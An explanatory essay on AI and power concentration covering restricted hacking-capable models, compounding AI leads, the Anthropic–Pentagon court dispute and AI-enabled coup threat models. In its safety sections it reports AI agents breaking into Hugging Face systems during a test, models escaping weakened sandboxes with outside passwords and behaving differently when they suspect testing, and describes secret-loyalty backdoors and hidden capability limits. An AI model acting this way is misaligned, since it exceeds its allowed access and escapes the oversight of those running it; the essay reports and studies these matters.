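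Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and it offered up to $100 million in credits towards the cost. In June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

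The public got a comparable model on 9 June, about two months after the announcement, when Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for everyone. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that the difference is Fable 5's classifiers, programs that check each request for dangerous subjects such as hacking and biology. If they flag a request, Fable 5 refuses it or passes it to an older, weaker model, and tells the user. Customers could therefore use Anthropic's best model for most purposes, but not for the kind of work that had led the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

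The US government also influenced who could use these models. The announcements listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved. Fable 5 was also temporarily unavailable.

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, without an invitation to Glasswing, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In early testing, the filters on the public Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

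Anthropic's own tests suggest that an ability does not stay confined to the most restricted models for long. On a test of 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3%. Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic recommends for everyday work, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards turned off, and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. The safeguards keep most Opus 5.5 customers from using its ability to find flaws.

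### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted a set of abilities rather than a whole model. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them
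- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal

OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of an operating system.

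OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests. On a set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also added classifiers and monitoring. A small group of "alpha testers" chosen by OpenAI got access to the full hacking abilities first, and other defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

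The public waited less time for Astra than for Mythos Preview's successor, but the most capable hacking model became harder to get. On 5 November OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that it went first to a limited number of customers in a programme for people who test defences by attacking them. This group was smaller than the group of defenders who could by then expect access to Astra's full abilities.

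### The mathematics model

In September OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

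OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts generated by a model it had not released to the public. It decided which problems to pose, about 4,000 in all, and which results were important enough to publish. Mathematicians could read the proofs but could not pose their own problems to the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

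An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing they used. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but not the prompts or the model's name (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*), so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

Mathematicians can check many of the proofs, because about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Checking a proof in Lean does not establish that the result is new or important, and the other 58% have no Lean version. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A few errors among hundreds of papers do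 not discredit the whole collection, but mathematicians may need months or years to judge the largest claims.

OpenAI had made earlier discoveries with models it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions one from May, when a model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, about a month before its release (thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Unlike AT&T, which hid magnetic recording for decades, OpenAI advertised what its private models could do, though those advertisements are the main evidence outsiders have about the models.

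### Safety and self-interest

The safety case for restricting a model is strongest when the risk is hacking. A model that can find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, but defenders need time to fix a flaw and persuade people to install the fix, while attackers can exploit it at once. Releasing a powerful new model to everyone on the same day therefore favors attackers. A few months of restricted access let the maintainers of widely used software start fixing flaws before attackers can use the model. A developer that restricts access can also widen it later.

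A model kept from the public can still cause harm by its own actions. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe harm if a malicious person misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorised. Such unauthorised actions can happen while the model is still in the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. When OpenAI later simulated similar conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

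Anthropic ran a similar check on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the newest model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which Anthropic accepts makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

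Restricting access also helps the companies that do it. OpenAI sees selling hacking defences as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). Access is worth more to a security company if its competitors do not have it. An unnamed firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can take an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

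The choice of partners raises a similar concern. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, were among the first to receive Mythos Preview. Including them made sense because billions of people use their software, but the same reasoning will usually favour companies that are already large. In 1586 London's patent holders also argued that only "knowne men", a group to which they belonged, could be trusted with a dangerous technology.

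Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, which Konwinski also describes, are the clearest evidence of self-interest. They made Fable 5 less effective for people building frontier language models, including by designing new chips or the software that trains a model across many machines. In the model's documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic justified the policy by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would keep Claude from helping the people most willing to break that rule.

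Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on Fable 5 after researchers complained, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June. The model still refused the restricted requests or passed them to a weaker model, but it now told the user. *Behold Mythos!* accepts the restrictions on hacking as reasonable while security teams prepare, but objects to the limits Anthropic had hidden, comparing them to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own.

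Anthropic could reply that a careless competitor with a faster route to powerful AI endangers everyone, unlike an ordinary competitor of Microsoft. This argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic had accepted the same limits itself. In November it went some way towards this. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it kept some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, roughly at the level of Opus 5.5. This slows Anthropic as well as its competitors only if its own researchers use the same versions, rather than ones without the limits.

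Anthropic also says that its newest protections against distillation reduce the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. That would leave MiniMax with 1 to 10 billion of the tokens it allegedly took from Claude, and DeepSeek needed an amount within that range to train its smaller models. Copying would be much harder but still possible, and followers might fall further behind.

*All Watched Over*, a Windows on Theory essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues more broadly against leaving advanced AI to governments and a few "safety conscious" companies. It accepts that the risks are real but points out that real threats have often led to losses of freedom that people later regretted. Soviet spies were active in America in the McCarthy period, and terrorists were a real threat when the National Security Agency was collecting data on ordinary people. The essay recommends testing both the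 risks and the safeguards, and warns that centralised control is unlikely to give way to a decentralised future on its own. This is a good argument for time limits and outside review, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to release a particular model that can break into well-defended computers today.

### How a lead could grow

Hadshar suggests in 80,000 Hours that a lead in AI may compound, because a developer could use its best model to make a better one, then use that one to make the next. Competitors may start the same process later, but if they are far enough behind, or the leader's first gain is large enough, the leader might keep its advantage for good. Printers and telephone companies could not compound a lead this way, because their machines could not design better machines.

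A simple example shows how much depends on whether progress speeds up. Suppose a follower always reaches a given level of capability four months after the leader. Capability here is a made-up number that starts at 1 for the leader, and no real test measures it so neatly.

In the steady case, capability doubles every four months. The leader is always one doubling ahead, so it is twice as capable as the follower.

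In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes four months, but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, because better models speed up the research. The second doubling takes three months, the third takes two and a quarter, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.75² + … = 16 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) months

The follower goes through exactly the same acceleration, four months later.

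| Month | Leader, steady | Follower, steady | Leader, accelerating | Follower, accelerating | Leader's advantage when accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 | 2.7 times |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 5.3 | 5 times |
| 15 | 13 | 6.7 | 797 | 16.5 | 48 times |

In both cases the lag stays at four months, so measurements of lag such as Epoch AI's would be the same whether the leader was twice as capable or 48 times as capable. A short, stable lag is reassuring only if progress is not speeding up.

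Acceleration would also make secrecy more valuable. Suppose the leading company keeps each new model private for two months. Its private model would always be about 1.4 times as capable as its public one in the steady case, but about 14 times as capable by month 15 in the accelerating case. If the company had that large an advantage in hacking, Hadshar's concern that one company might break into many military AI systems at once would be much more realistic than it is now.

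The accelerating curve cannot continue. However many doublings are added, their total time stays below 16 months, so capability would have to become infinite by then. Practical limits would interrupt it sooner. The tenth doubling takes only nine days, but developers spend weeks or months pre-training a model. Faster researchers would still have to wait for large experiments to finish, and for other companies to make chips, build data centres and supply electricity. Discoveries may also become harder as researchers use up the easier ones.

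Safety measures can also slow a leading company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. But these measures depend on the company's willingness to accept delays and use extra computing while its competitors carry on.

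When the leader's progress slows, the follower begins to catch up. If the leader stopped improving at month 15, the follower would match it at month 19. Faster research alone would not produce lasting lock-in. The leader would also have to use those four months to gain something the follower could not take back, such as control of the chip supply or of a government.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

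Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, one of the few direct measures of automation in AI research, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The rise is fast, but the index has serious limits. It covers only one company, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures who leads the work, not how quickly the work gets done. If AI finished its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because the tasks Claude leads still take time, supervision and computing power.

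Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. In the accelerating example, progress reaches twice its original rate at month 8, when the leader is only 2.7 times as capable as the follower. Anthropic's finding is therefore good evidence that the industry is not in the late, explosive part of such a curve, but it does not rule out the first few months, when the two curves are hard to tell apart.

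The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence, because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic says AI now produces more than 90% of its code under engineers' supervision, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a company whose engineers write code ten times faster may spend more time waiting for chips to run those experiments.

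OpenAI's mathematical results are more impressive as research, since specialists had failed for decades to solve many of the problems. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check many proofs with little computation, whereas a developer may have to train a frontier model to find out whether a new training method works on one. Progress in mathematics is therefore a reason to expect better ideas for AI research, but not necessarily much faster testing of them.

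Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own private models, but outsiders have begun to examine it. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, published an assessment of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, four days before the company released Fable 5.2 (Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026)). Assessors need access to unreleased models and internal records because someone who saw only a company's products might not be able to tell that its research was speeding up.

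## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the need for human cooperation

AI developers also decide what customers may do with their models. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's limits and tried to cut the company off from military business. Because the dispute went to court, it is unusually well documented, and it shows how much control each side has over the models.

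### What Anthropic refused

The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails and declarations to reconstruct what happened next. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

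In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the new kinds of surveillance AI had made possible, so a promise to obey it would protect people less than it seemed to. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

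The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about who had the right to decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier could have a veto over the department. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

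A serious argument for Hegseth's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses, because the military then cannot be sure that a critical system will work when it needs it.

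### What the government did

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national security requires. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

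Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

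The department's written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But the government could not immediately stop using Claude. In late March the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In April the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, the model Anthropic was withholding from the public, according to news reports that the court cited.

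### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, as reported in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under the ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not organise a boycott of Anthropic for its criticism.

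The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, deferred more to the military. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

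The difference in the statutes' wording mattered a great deal. The statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the developer's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

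For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* notes. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

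The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

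### Who controls a model after delivery?

The two courts' descriptions of Anthropic's control over Claude also seem to conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model stays the same until it is replaced with a newly trained one. On this account, the two restrictions were only contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

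Both descriptions can be accurate because they apply at different times. A developer cannot control a copy that the government already has, but it decides what the next version will refuse to do. A military that wants the best available AI will want that version within months. It could keep using the old one, as a printer could keep using an old press, but it would fall behind any rival that upgraded.

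Trained limits have already hindered officials. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals were easy to notice, but Michael was more concerned about limits nobody could see. He warned in his memorandum that the department would be operating a "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao also called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

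Lin found no evidence of a backdoor. She noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. That concession weakens the case for singling out Anthropic. But it is less reassuring about AI in general, because it means the military would have the same difficulty with every supplier.

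The state's best protection against a refusal was the ability to buy from someone else. Montesinos had that option with Peru's congressmen but not with its television channels. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer can hold out against a government only if its competitors are much worse or also refuse. Competition between developers therefore keeps any one company from dominating the market but also makes it easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants.

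Governments can also do more to press a company than take their business elsewhere. When RCA refused to sell tubes to shipowners, the Navy officers who had helped create it could only complain. Hegseth could threaten to commandeer Anthropic's product and to cut the company off from a large part of the economy. Courts have partly undone the second threat, and no court has had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to remove safety limits from a model.

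### Why rulers have needed other people

Governments have always needed large numbers of people for killing and surveillance, the two uses at issue. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can lose a file or give it to a journalist, and workers can strike. A ruler who expects this will avoid giving some orders, so the check can work even when nobody openly refuses. If AI systems did these jobs, the ruler would need consent only from the people who controlled the AI.

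Two figures in Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile suggest that large undertakings, whether public or private, have needed the cooperation of far more people than a few loyal followers. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret government programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million.

These totals overstate the number of people who could have stopped anything. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so they could not object to it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did know and left for reasons of conscience in 1944, but the work went on without him. Amazon can likewise replace a warehouse worker who quits. Refusal matters most when it comes from people who understand what they are being asked to do and would be hard to replace.

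A simple calculation shows why even their number is important. Suppose an illegal order will fail if any one of *n* such people refuses, and each has a 99% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

0.99ⁿ

If each person needed to carry out an order independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is about 90% with 10 people, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. If AI reduced the number needed from 500 to 10, an order that would almost certainly have failed would probably succeed. Real people don't decide independently. They watch what their colleagues do, and rulers promote those they expect to obey, as Montesinos did in Peru's army. Both make large groups more obedient than this calculation implies, but one visible refusal can also spread.

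Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar applied this reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- People inside a developer give its models a secret loyalty, which stays hidden when governments and armies start to use them.
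- A few people keep for themselves the systems that are best at work such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Each side in the Pentagon dispute feared something on this list. The hidden biases that worried the department are a mild version of the secret loyalty. Amodei's worry was closer to the first item. In an essay published in January, he had called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The report's proposals would give neither side sole control. Developers would train models to obey the law, outsiders would check the models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most powerful systems.

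### Four kinds of power

The sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. He separates military power (organised force) from political power (the state's regulation of a territory) because the people who command armies are not always the people who run governments. A map of AI and power concentration published on LessWrong in 2026 uses these four sources as its framework, and they are also convenient for comparing AI with earlier media.

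| Source of power | Whose cooperation it needs | What control of a medium can do | What sufficiently capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Clergy, teachers, journalists | Spread some ideas and suppress others | Write and adapt the message for each person |
| Economic | Workers and managers | Earn monopoly profits and exclude competitors | Do the work |
| Military | Soldiers and officers | Encourage one's own side and recruit for it | Operate weapons and attack computer systems |
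| Political | Officials, judges, police | Win votes and hide abuses | Process files, monitor people, enforce rules |

Everything in the third column works by influencing people or withholding something from them. Nazi radio won votes and recruits, but it could not arrest anyone. The fourth column contains work that people now do, which is the strongest reason for treating AI as different from printing, telephones, broadcasting and search engines. That reason holds even if AI is no more persuasive than any of them.

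Another danger suggested by Mann's scheme is that the same few models could soon do work for priests, merchants, generals and ministers. These groups have often belonged to separate organisations, so one could resist another. Anthropic sold Claude to weapons contractors, health agencies and the Treasury, and when the president wanted to punish the company he had to issue orders across the whole federal government. A developer with that many customers has some influence in each of these areas, though selling a model to an army is very different from commanding the army.

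### States, force and the East India Company

A common reply to fears about AI companies is that states still have the soldiers and the courts. The Pentagon dispute mostly supports this reply. Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, had no way to stop officials from using a model it had delivered as they liked. It defended itself with lawsuits, and it won where a judge was willing to restrain the government.

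In a Bloomberg column, the leadership scholar Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies with the East India Company, a precedent for private power outside communication. The Company was a private business with shareholders, chartered by the English Crown in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India, doing nearly everything a government does.

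The comparison shows that private companies could govern people long before AI, so that possibility is not new. Unlike the media monopolies in this history, the Company controlled land, taxes and force. But it also needed a vast number of people to obey it, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Parliament had regulated the Company since 1773 without removing it from power, but when much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, its rule collapsed politically even though the British won the war. An AI company whose systems could fight and collect taxes would not face such a mutiny unless the systems themselves refused to obey.

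The end of the East India Company is a warning against relying on the state to solve the problem. In 1858 the British government took over the Company's territories and army, but Indians were still ruled from Britain. If a government took control of a dominant AI developer, the danger of a private takeover would fall, but an organisation that already had an army would gain the same capability. Pointing out that states have force and law therefore does much more to address fears about companies than fears about presidents.

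Law can restrain a president only if other officials apply it and the president obeys. Lin's ruling shows that this still happens. The D.C. Circuit's first response shows the limits of this restraint, since the judges were reluctant to intervene during a war. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit if the person giving the orders can influence the law or how government lawyers interpret it.

### How soon could AI do the work?

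All this assumes AI systems that can replace most of the people a ruler needs, and nobody has such systems now. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Organisations will likewise need time to learn what AI does well, and they will be slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to become supervising AI, which would leave people able to refuse to cooperate.

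The military's use of Claude is mixed evidence for this. Intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024, and by March 2026 it was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in The Week. That is quick for an institution known for slow purchasing. But the military said that people made the final decisions in the Iran conflict, and the argument about cooperation depends more on how many people AI replaces than on how many use it.

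Caution may slow a usurper less than a hospital. A hospital will reject a system that makes a fatal mistake once in a thousand cases, while someone trying to seize power might accept far worse. He also would not have to automate the whole economy. Automating the police, the army and a few ministries might be enough for a while, though he would still depend on people to produce fuel, repair machines and keep data centres running, and those people could stop work. The slow spread of AI therefore probably protects better against a lasting regime without workers than against a sudden coup, whose plotters need to do without certain soldiers and officials for only a few days.

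### The staff of AI companies

AI developers need researchers who are scarce and expensive, which gives those researchers some influence. In March 2026, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage the people who understand the technology best from debating its dangers. Staff also objected publicly in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

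Employees can protest a military contract more easily than they can block it. OpenAI had announced its agreement with the Pentagon two weeks before its employees signed their brief. To block a contract, enough of the people needed to fulfil it would have to refuse together, and a contract to supply an existing model may need very few people. Employees have more influence over the next model, because the company cannot build it without them. That influence would shrink if AI took over the research. The same change could make a developer's lead compound, so employees could lose their leverage just as their employer became most powerful.

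### Models that refuse orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse what a decent person in those jobs would refuse. Anthropic tries to do this with Claude. In Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic notes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed many others to help them. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

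Such refusals could be more dependable than human ones in some ways. A model has no family to threaten and no career to lose, and outsiders can test it in advance with thousands of imaginary orders, which they could never do with an army. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, and it can change both. It also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining, because a model that resisted might be dangerous if its values were wrong. This precaution is sensible, but it means that Claude's refusal would last only until someone with control of the training removed it. The constitution also cannot be read as a promise about every model an army might use, because it covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some of its specialised ones do not fully fit it.

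Copies of a model also lack the variety of a crowd. If a hundred people each have a 99% chance of obeying and decide independently, they will all obey only 37% of the time. A hundred copies of one model have the same weights and will usually respond to the same order in the same way, so the chance that all of them obey stays close to 99%. If the training works, every copy refuses, but any wording that gets around it will probably work on every copy. A ruler could also try the order privately as often as he liked, whereas an officer who asked one regiment after another to fire on a crowd would soon be exposed. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety, unless the developers had all trained them to accept the same orders.

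The September ruling makes this kind of check riskier for developers who sell to the military. Under the majority's reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good, and the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's. In principle, a model could still satisfy a contract for "all lawful uses" if it refused only clearly illegal orders, which American soldiers already have a duty to disobey. But a soldier judges an order when he receives it and can answer for his decision in court, while a model's developer has to settle much of that judgement in training, before anyone knows what the order will be. In 2026 neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon was willing to let the other decide what a model should refuse.
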